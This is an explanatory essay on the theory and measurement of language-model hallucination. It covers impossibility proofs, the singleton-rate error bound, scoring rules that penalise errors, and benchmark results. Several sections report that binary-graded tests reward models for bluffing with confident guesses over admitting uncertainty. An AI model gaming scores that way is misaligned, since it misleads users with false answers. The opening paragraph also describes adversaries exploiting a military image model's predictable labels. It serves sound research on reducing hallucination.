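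An opponent can also change the truth without changing the input. Suppose an army learns that the other side's image model labels anything under a certain canvas cover as a fuel tanker. It can then put missile launchers under those covers. This is a small-scale version of the diagonal proof, which takes every model's answer and defines the truth to be different. So the premise that looks most contrived in civilian use is less far-fetched in war. Failure is not certain, because an opponent can do this only where it can predict the model's answer and control the facts. But a low average error rate measured in peacetime gives no protection against this tactic.

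### Halting and incompleteness

Every program fails on some problems that were not constructed to make it fail. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program gets this right in every case. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, show that a model which always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could put the correct answers to those in a table, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem. They point out that users ask whether a loop in their code will terminate.

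The word "always" matters in that argument. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers systems that may also abstain, and examines how many questions they can answer without ever being wrong. The axioms of arithmetic prove some statements and refute others. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, so one that never errs must abstain on some statements that can be proved or refuted. This limit applies to programs of any design, but only in some subjects. In Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, a method exists that decides every statement. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list Presburger arithmetic as prone to hallucination, because the method's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.

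In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) make the much broader claim that every stage of a model's work, from gathering training data to checking the output, carries some probability of hallucination that nobody can remove. Their main argument starts from the fact that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in theory simulate any program. They reason that no general method can then predict when a model will stop, so a model cannot compute in advance what it will produce and could produce anything, including falsehoods.

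The last steps of the argument do not follow. Consider a program that prints true sums, such as 1 + 1 = 2, until a search running alongside it succeeds. There may be no way to tell whether the program will stop, yet it never prints anything false. In practice, the software that runs a language model also cuts off the output after a set number of tokens, so the model always stops. Even if the argument worked, a probability above zero could be one in a million or one in 10³⁰, and that difference matters to users.

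The incompleteness argument of Banerjee and colleagues, loosely modelled on Kurt Gödel's theorem, considers a model that might state that there are true facts beyond those in its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, the training data cannot verify it, and Banerjee and colleagues count that as a hallucination too. But the statement is obviously true, so a model that produces it has made no mistake. It takes no theorem to show that every finite collection of text leaves facts out, and a missing fact leads to a false statement only if the model guesses at it.

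Their argument about retrieving facts has a similar weakness. Their proof that picking the right item is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it in every case, depends on letting the data grow without limit and encoding the request as an arbitrary program. A search through a finite archive can fail for many reasons, but it is not undecidable. They also told chatbots to keep adding countdown phrases before a sentence, an instruction that no finite output can satisfy. A chatbot could have answered correctly by pointing this out. Bowen Xu makes the same reply to impossibility arguments in general, that a model can say when a question has no answer.

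### The open world

Bowen Xu still thinks hallucination is inevitable, but for a different reason. In what he calls a closed world, the cases a model handles in use follow the same pattern as its training data, so more data can make errors rare. In an open world, time and tasks have no fixed limits, and the future may not resemble the past. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered.

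He divides hallucinations into two types. False memorisation contradicts something in the training data, and developers can correct it because the data are finite. False generalisation happens when past experience fits several conclusions and the model picks the wrong one. No amount of past data can rule this out. Training a second model to detect the errors doesn't solve the problem, because the detector must also generalise. A model that answered only from memory would be useless, because it could not work out 1 × 2 even after learning that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling means adding a number to itself.

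This argument is less rigorous than the diagonal proof but closer to the difficulty that armed forces face, because it concerns a changing world and doesn't need a specially constructed ground truth. It shows that any system that generalises from experience, including a person, will sometimes be wrong. It leaves open whether a model must present its guesses as fact, which is part of what makes an error a hallucination, and it gives no error rate. Xu accepts that developers can make hallucinations negligible in a narrow enough field.

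### Whether the transformer is to blame

The diagonal argument and the halting problem apply to any program, so the transformer is not the main cause of hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues point out that the results are the same for other kinds of network. The transformer does have a weakness of its own in combining facts in a single step.

Suppose a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771, and then asks for the birthday of Frédéric's father. The answer requires function composition, which means applying one function ("father of") and then another ("birthday of") to the result. A transformer moves information between tokens through attention layers, in which each token receives a weighted average of information from the others. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved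 that one such layer cannot compose functions reliably when

n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

Here n is the number of entries in each function's table, H is the number of attention heads (averages computed in parallel), d is how many numbers each head passes on, and p is the number of bits in each of those numbers.

The proof splits the information among three people. In the Chopin example, Grace knows everyone's father, Faye knows everyone's birthday, and Xavier knows whom the question is about. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace sends the father's name. Faye does not know which name matters, so she has to send her whole table of birthdays, which takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, two different tables will produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is correct. An attention layer can carry only H(d + 1)p bits from Faye's part of the prompt.

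As an illustration, 32 heads with 128 numbers each and 16 bits per number give room for 66,048 bits. The limit then takes effect at about 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries, the layer must get at least 17% of randomly chosen questions wrong.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this proof does not hold for models with more than one layer, and real models have many. Writing out an intermediate step also helps, because a model that first writes "Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin" has only one lookup left to do. For long chains of lookups, though, the number of written steps a single-layer model needs can grow at least in proportion to √(n/Hdp). Peng and colleagues also show that, if a widely believed conjecture about computer memory is true, models with many layers cannot solve some reasoning problems in a single pass once the prompt is long enough.

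Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, removed the need for a conjecture. They proved that a model with L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L compositions if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. A model with one more layer can do it at a modest size, and so can a single layer that writes out L steps. The theorem is important for the theory of how depth and written reasoning help, but it says little about ordinary prompts. With the same illustrative values and only two layers, the prompt would need more than 10¹²⁰⁰ tokens before the theorem applied. Failures may well begin much sooner, and Peng and colleagues report examples of chatbots failing on short prompts, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

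*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, notes that other researchers have linked the composition limit to hallucination. The link is plausible for questions that combine several facts from a long document, such as which unit a named officer's commander belongs to. It cannot explain the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, because that question required no composition. A transformer that fails to combine two facts can still answer "I don't know", and whether it does depends mostly on training. The statistical lower limits on a base model's errors do not depend on network type. A new design trained on the same text in the same way would have no better information about Kalai's birthday.

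## Why training on text produces false statements

A base model trained only on true sentences will still write some false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the task of writing a true statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is true. A model that wrote only true statements would in effect have judged every candidate and rejected the false ones. So if no model can reliably judge statements on a subject, no model can reliably write true ones about it. Unlike the diagonal argument, this proof gives a rate of false statements, and someone with access to the training data could estimate most of what that rate depends on.

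### From judging statements to writing them

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible statements, which excludes gibberish, and divides it into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. The training text is a sample from a distribution p that contains no errors. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. If the errors are plausible falsehoods, err is the share of the model's total output that is hallucinated.

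Kalai and colleagues call the judging job Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from p, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can act as the judge. Software accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test statements that this judge gets wrong. The theorem is

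err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The calibration term, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in A, the set of statements the judge accepts, and the share of the training text that does.

The judge can fail by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. An accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the judging test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Now suppose that wrongly rejected valid statements make up 30% of the training text. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output,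 and the rest of the 30% must be errors.

One example is a person whose birthday is missing from the training data. If we leave aside "I don't know" for now, the possible answers are one true date and 364 false ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the test. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the actual rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

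The judge exists only for the proof, which doesn't rely on transformers or next-word prediction. Any distribution over texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and people also speak one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues therefore see no special statistical significance in the "autocomplete" view of language models. The errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text. A network that drafted whole paragraphs at once would face the same limit if developers trained it to match that distribution.

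### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. The loss is high when the model gives low probability to text that people actually wrote. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, work out what happens to the loss if someone multiplies the probability of every accepted statement by 1 + α and rescales so that the total is still 1. The loss changes by

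log(1 + α p̂(A)) − p(A) log(1 + α)

For small α this is about α(p̂(A) − p(A)). Suppose 70% of the model's output falls in A but only 60% of the training text does. Slightly lowering the probabilities the model gives to outputs in A (a negative α) then reduces the loss. Training keeps making changes that reduce the loss, so it should settle only where δ is close to zero. This assumes the network is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, a mild assumption for a large model. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

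A small δ does not require knowledge, since a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero and be wrong nearly all the time. A small δ also differs from what users usually mean by calibration, which is that a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of calibration and separates whether samples match a distribution from whether confidence reflects correctness. The theorem concerns something close to the first of these, so it gives no reason to fear that making a chatbot's stated confidence more accurate will make it hallucinate more.

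Accurate confidence does not prevent false statements either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that was always wrong and always put its confidence at 0% would have no calibration error.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is useful only if someone can estimate how often the judge will be wrong. The judge does well on spelling because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none, so learning a thousand of them does not help with the next. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary facts. They model them as questions that each have one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a limit for such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), but without prompts or the option of abstaining.

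The limit depends on how often a new question will concern someone missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the data alone. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each giving one person's birthday, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. If one example is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 do not mention that person. The next example should therefore have about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. This share, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, is the singleton rate, sr.

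For a person missing from the data, the correct date might as well be drawn after training has finished, since nothing in the training depended on it. Whatever the judge does, it will on average be wrong half the time. If 20% of questions concern such people, 2 × err_iiv comes to at least about 20%. Kalai and colleagues put this into the first theorem and get, with 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

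where N is the number of training examples. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The third term allows for an unlucky sample. They also prove that some calibrated method achieves an error rate close to the singleton rate. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the results are as follows.

| Training examples | Allowance for an unlucky sample | Every method errs at least | Some calibrated method errs at most |
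|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | No limit (below zero) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The true rate is probably near 20% whether a model is trained on a million examples or 100 million. The guarantee is weaker for the model trained on a million because the allowance in the proof is larger, not because the model is better. Any δ above zero lowers the guarantee further.

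The method in the last column memorises every birthday it has seen, even those it saw once, and errs only on people it has never seen. The 20% therefore does not imply that the facts that appear once are the ones the model gets wrong. Those facts matter because their number indicates how many people the method has never seen.

The 20% is also a share of training examples, although informal summaries often call it a share of facts. If eight examples out of ten give Einstein's birthday and the other two come from obituaries of different people, two of the three facts appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate applies when people ask about each fact in proportion to how often it appears in the training data. Someone who asked only about obscure people would see a much higher rate.

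Cleaning the data and adding examples of "I don't know" would not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for both. A calibrated model abstains as often as the training text does. But the people who wrote that text abstained when they lacked the answer, which does not show whether the model lacks it. In the proof, the method in the last column says "I don't know" at the right overall rate for each question and otherwise picks a date at random.

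Most of the evidence linking singletons to hallucination comes from small experiments. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which varying the novelty of the training set changed the hallucination rate as Kalai and Vempala had predicted. Repeating the test on a commercial model would require access to its training data.

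Singletons do not explain every error. Country capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is about zero, so the limit gives no information about them, and models rarely get them wrong. But a model can still get a frequent fact wrong if it is a poor fit for the task. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of". It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

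Hard computations, distribution shift and falsehoods in the training text also cause errors. In a case of distribution shift, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may answer a more familiar question instead.

### What a system gives up by never hallucinating

Kalai and colleagues limit their result in a heading of the 2025 paper, "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Their counterexample, a database-and-calculator program, can avoid hallucinating because δ, its miscalibration, is large. Their theorem implies that any model that avoids errors on unlearnable facts must be miscalibrated in this sense, and in the 2026 version they conclude that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated".

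Horokh and Rizzo check the theorem against three models that never err. The first matches the training distribution perfectly, which would take a prohibitive amount of data. The second always says "I don't know". If the training text says this 10% of the time, the model's calibration error, δ, is 0.9, which cancels the 90% that the judge's mistakes contribute. The third picks uniformly from all valid statements and has a δ of zero, so calibration does not force a model to hallucinate if it already has all the facts.

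More realistically, a model might repeat only statements from its training data. If 20% of valid text concerns facts it has never seen, its δ is about 0.2, again just enough to cancel the limit. But miscalibration does not guarantee accuracy. A model that gave 1 January as everyone's birthday would have a δ close to 1 and be wrong for 364 of every 365 people. Post-training can therefore remove the statistical pressure to guess, but it still has to teach the model to abstain instead. Many tests discourage abstention by giving no credit for "I don't know".

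In the birthday example, a system that abstained whenever it had no data would make no errors but leave about 20% of questions unanswered. If it abstained on half of those questions and guessed on the rest, its error rate would be about 10%. The limit applies to the sum of errors and unanswered questions. Developers can choose the split between the two, but lowering the sum requires more information.

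A system that answers only from a fixed list gives up much more than obscure birthdays. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" for any chance that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Under two assumptions, they prove that a model that innovates at all almost certainly hallucinates:

- True statements are rare among all possible statements, numbering at most K.
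- All statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

If U is the set of missing statements, the probability that an innovating model hallucinates is at least 1 − K/|U|, which is close to 1. This holds whether the model spreads its new statements widely, in which case nearly all are false because truths are rare, or concentrates on a few, in which case it has no way to choose the true ones. Under these assumptions, a model must therefore give up innovation entirely to avoid hallucination. Giving up calibration is not enough, and more training data will not help as long as the model innovates.

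The second assumption is very strong. It suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where "3 + 8 = 11" and "3 + 8 = 12" may both be missing from the data yet are not equally likely to be true. A calculator can innovate in this sense without making mistakes. The assumption also fails for a summary of a new document, because the document makes some new sentences far more likely to be true than others.

Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and chatbots judge whether each generated sentence could be a review. The hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. These models chose each word based on at most the six words before it, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the pattern holds for modern language models. They add that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination even while innovation continues.

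The database program therefore cannot reword, summarise, combine facts or answer unforeseen questions, which is what people use a language model for. A system can do these things without hallucinating if it writes new statements only where a pattern or a source determines the answer, but it has to recognise those cases. The database program looks for a matching entry, whereas a neural network has no such list of what it has learned.

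### Avoiding every falsehood and covering every truth

Theorists have also studied how much of the truth a model must leave out to stop making errors. Suppose that an endless series of serial numbers is either complete or missing exactly one number. A program sees valid numbers one at a time, in any order, and must name valid numbers it has not yet seen. It can follow the rule of never naming the smallest number that has not appeared. If 7 is missing from the series, the program may wrongly name it a few times early on, but once 1 to 6 have appeared, 7 is the smallest number not yet seen and the program never names it again.

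If the series has no gap, the same rule always withholds a valid number. To cover every valid number, the program would have to determine whether the missing number is invalid or has not come up yet, which no finite set of examples can show.

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can learn to generate valid strings from a language without being told which language it is. They defined a language as a set of valid strings and considered any list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. After seeing enough strings from one of them, the algorithm can always reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid. This surprised theorists because identifying the language is impossible for most interesting lists. But their algorithm eventually produced only valid strings by producing a narrower and narrower range of them, and they asked whether this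 was necessary.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that a language generator generally cannot avoid invalid output and still be able to produce every valid string. An algorithm is consistent if, with enough examples, it eventually produces only valid strings that are not in its training data. It has breadth if it can eventually produce all of them. When no algorithm can always identify which language in a list its examples come from, no generator in a very broad class can have both properties for that list. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time, even one that uses a code interpreter. If such a generator had both properties, its possible outputs would exactly match the unseen valid strings, and a program could identify the language by checking which strings the generator can produce, which contradicts the assumption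 that identification is impossible.

This explains why cautious models tend to be repetitive, but both requirements are extreme. Breadth requires a model to cover every valid string, although no user needs every true sentence. Consistency requires invalid strings to have zero probability, whereas an ordinary language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* notes that a weaker form of breadth is possible for every countable list of languages, since an algorithm can cover half of the valid strings, in a suitable measure, and still stop making errors. The paper also shows that, for uncountable collections of languages, more breadth can require allowing a higher rate of errors.

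Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that the algorithm can achieve both consistency and breadth for any countable list if it is given invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the serial-number example, a label saying that 7 does not exist is enough. Pretraining provides almost no labelled falsehoods, whereas post-training can provide many, which is a good theoretical reason to expect post-training to help. The theorem assumes correct labels and sets no limit on how many the algorithm will need. For arbitrary facts the number would be huge, since ruling out every wrong birthday for one person takes 364 labels, while a single example of the right date would be enough.

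### Karpowicz's auction of ideas

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the obstacle in how a model combines what it has learned. He pictures the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. Ideally the process would have four properties:

- The parts report their knowledge truthfully.
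- The answer carries no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves in three separate settings that a model cannot always have all four. The first proof treats the model's parts as independent agents and uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which shows that a system of payments that rewards honest bidding cannot also balance its budget when the bidders compete over the same thing. This proof therefore requires at least one relevant fact that all the parts hold and compete to assert.

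In the second setting, each part gives probabilities for the next token, and a strictly convex penalty scores them. The conflict arises when two parts give different probabilities to the token that occurs. The third setting is a simplified transformer, which adds up the parts' scores for each token before turning the totals into probabilities. Under the rule Karpowicz chose for crediting each part, the combined answer always has more confidence than the parts supplied, but under another rule the gap can disappear.

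These assumptions make the result much narrower than the title suggests, and Karpowicz writes that it is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". He uses "hallucination" to mean excess confidence, and an answer with excess confidence may still be true. A gain in confidence can also be justified. Suppose two analysts start with even odds that a bridge is down, and each then sees independent evidence that makes them 80% sure. Together they should be 94% sure. If both read the same report, they should still be 80% sure. The arithmetic of combining scores does not show whether the evidence is independent.

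Karpowicz's own example shows how little the theorem rules out. A user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries, and the model has learned that they were negotiating a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. It could invent a deal that cuts tariffs by 15%, or it could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it does not know the outcome. Karpowicz objects that the second answer may seem irritating and unsatisfying, but it is true and uses everything the model has learned, so it is not a hallucination by the definition used here.

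Karpowicz also argues that a model's internal signals cannot, in the worst case, certify that an answer is true, because the facts lie outside the model. If someone supplies approved evidence, a separate program can in some cases check whether an answer goes beyond what that evidence implies. An answer that repeats a false report from the approved evidence would still pass the check.

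## Reducing hallucination by declining to answer

A model that replied "I don't know" to every question it would otherwise get wrong would never hallucinate, however little it had learned. Post-training has already made some models far more cautious. One obstacle to going further is that developers choose between versions of a model largely by test scores, and most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

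### Why guessing scores higher

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It knows the answers to 70 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. If it declines those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it will on average give 7.5 more correct answers, for a score of 77.5, and 22.5 false ones. The false answers don't lower its score, because accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.

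Kalai and colleagues show that the same holds for every test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. At least one possible answer always has some chance of being correct, so its expected score is above zero, while "I don't know" scores zero. Even a random date for an unknown birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. A vague but true answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for Kalai's own birthday, also scores zero on a test that requires a date.

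"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On one of the nine, the programming test SWE-bench, a broken repair and an admission of uncertainty both count as failures. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so bluffing can score higher than admitting uncertainty there too. Specialised hallucination tests exist, but a cautious model that does well on one of them will still lose points on the popular tests.

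Accuracy alone does not show how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. The company's later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. Although o4-mini was more accurate, it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers.

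### Putting a price on errors

The proposed remedy is one that some school and university entrance exams have long used. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

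This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer when p is above t and decline when it is below. The scores for the 100-question example are as follows.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for an error | Score if the model guesses the 30 | Score if it declines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 77.5 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 55 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 10 | 70 |
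| 0.9 | 9 | −125 | 70 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula yields 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is the value in the 2026 version. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, so they want each question to state its own scoring rule, in what they call an open rubric. The same model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and decline more often as the penalty rises. If the rule is left unstated, the model has no clear indication of how cautious to be, and no model can be best at every level of caution unless it is always right. They also want these rules added to popular existing tests, since developers can ignore a new test.

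GPT-5-mini's results show that a stated rule can change behaviour a great deal. When the researchers told it that errors carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5% of the questions instead of 63.2%. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just ahead of o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It was right on only about one in eleven of the questions it had previously declined, so declining had mostly prevented wrong answers.

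The weakness of the proposal, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to be careful in exams that mention penalties and keep guessing confidently in ordinary conversation. Marking replies as right, wrong or declined also leaves no category for one such as "I would guess 1998, but check".

### An experiment with four models

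Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026 to see which scoring rules would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple check, in which it answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it said "I don't know".

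The results below are for questions that did not mention a scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers come from comparing the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, so they are accurate only to about a percentage point.

| Model | Right without the check | Wrong without the check | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
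| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer judged on accuracy would have no reason to adopt it. With a penalty of even 1 for each wrong answer, the check raises every model's score. The penalty also changes the ranking. Grok 4 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points on accuracy, but with the penalty Claude leads by 7 points to 2.

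When the questions did state the scoring rule, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the check for that case. Declining was pointless, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

Telling the models the penalty did not make them cautious enough. In all cases but one, they declined more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 without the check, all four scored below zero, which is the score a program would get by answering "I don't know" to every question. The models either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to act on a correct estimate.

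The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring. Nobody trained a model on the new scores, so the claim that better tests would lead developers to build more reliable models is still a prediction, though a plausible one.

### Training a model to abstain

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If only correct answers earn points, training tends to eliminate "I don't know." But if each error loses a point, a random guess at an unknown birthday loses 0.99 points on average, while "I don't know" loses nothing. A correct answer for a well-known birthday, such as Einstein's, still earns a full point.

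To benefit from such rewards, a model has to distinguish between the two kinds of question. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a network's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is accurate. Training can strengthen the link between that information and the decision to answer.

A fixed penalty builds in a single threshold. The alternative is to train the model to give a confidence along with its answer and let users set their own thresholds. Kalai and colleagues cite one such project from 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Mehul Damani and others, on training models to reason about their uncertainty. A standard way to reward honest confidence is to subtract the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a correct answer also earns 1 point and the true chance of being right is p, the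 expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest, at p², when q equals p. For the guess with one chance in four of being right, a model that states 25% confidence earns an average reward of 0.06, and one that states 90% earns −0.36. Without the point for a correct answer, a model could earn the maximum reward by always answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence.

Both methods depend on the questions used in training. A model that learns to decline questions about obscure birthdays may still guess when asked about an obscure radar type. Developers also need to find out which questions the particular model gets wrong, for instance by asking each one several times, and reward it for declining to answer those.

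Adding facts during post-training is not a simple fix either. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on new information lowered the hallucination rate at first and later raised it. This may be because training a model to state facts it did not learn in pretraining also teaches it to make claims it has no basis for.

The gap between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini suggests that developers can greatly change how often a model abstains, though the two models also differ in other ways.

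### How often current models give wrong answers

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched it with 6,000 questions and a score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The company publishes three results for each model:

- accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly;
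- the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals;
- the net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or none to about 9%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, which here is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. A vendor could truthfully quote either 12% or 57% for the same responses.

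Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so the two models gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, no more than a third of Fable 5.2's share. But their caution also left at least a third of the questions without a full answer, and each model answered at most about two-thirds correctly. These limits follow from the net scores. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the highest, and the lowest of the three is 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored above that.

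Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. Fable 5.2 scores higher at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 9, Fable's same answers would score about −29, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher even if it had answered only a fifth of the questions correctly. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable, because it might have declined to answer more often if the questions had stated the higher penalty.

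A low hallucination rate can also be a sign that a model knows little. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On the test's first version, a similarly small model had a rate of 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy rises strongly with size among models whose weights are public, so these small models probably know little and got their low rates by declining to answer nearly every question.

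Across the three most recent Fable models, knowledge and guessing first increased together, then diverged. The figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong, as a share of responses not correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
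| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the shares of correct and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer instead of 1, Fable 5 would have scored nearly four points higher than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 then halved the share of wrong answers on a version of the test that lowered most models' scores. It did not decline to answer more often, and the improvement came mainly from greater knowledge.

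These results describe a product more than a single network, because Anthropic's system passes some messages that raise safety concerns to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests.

The leader on the first version also depended on the measure. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, at 44 to Fable's 43. GPT-6 Astra must have given slightly fewer correct answers but also fewer wrong ones.

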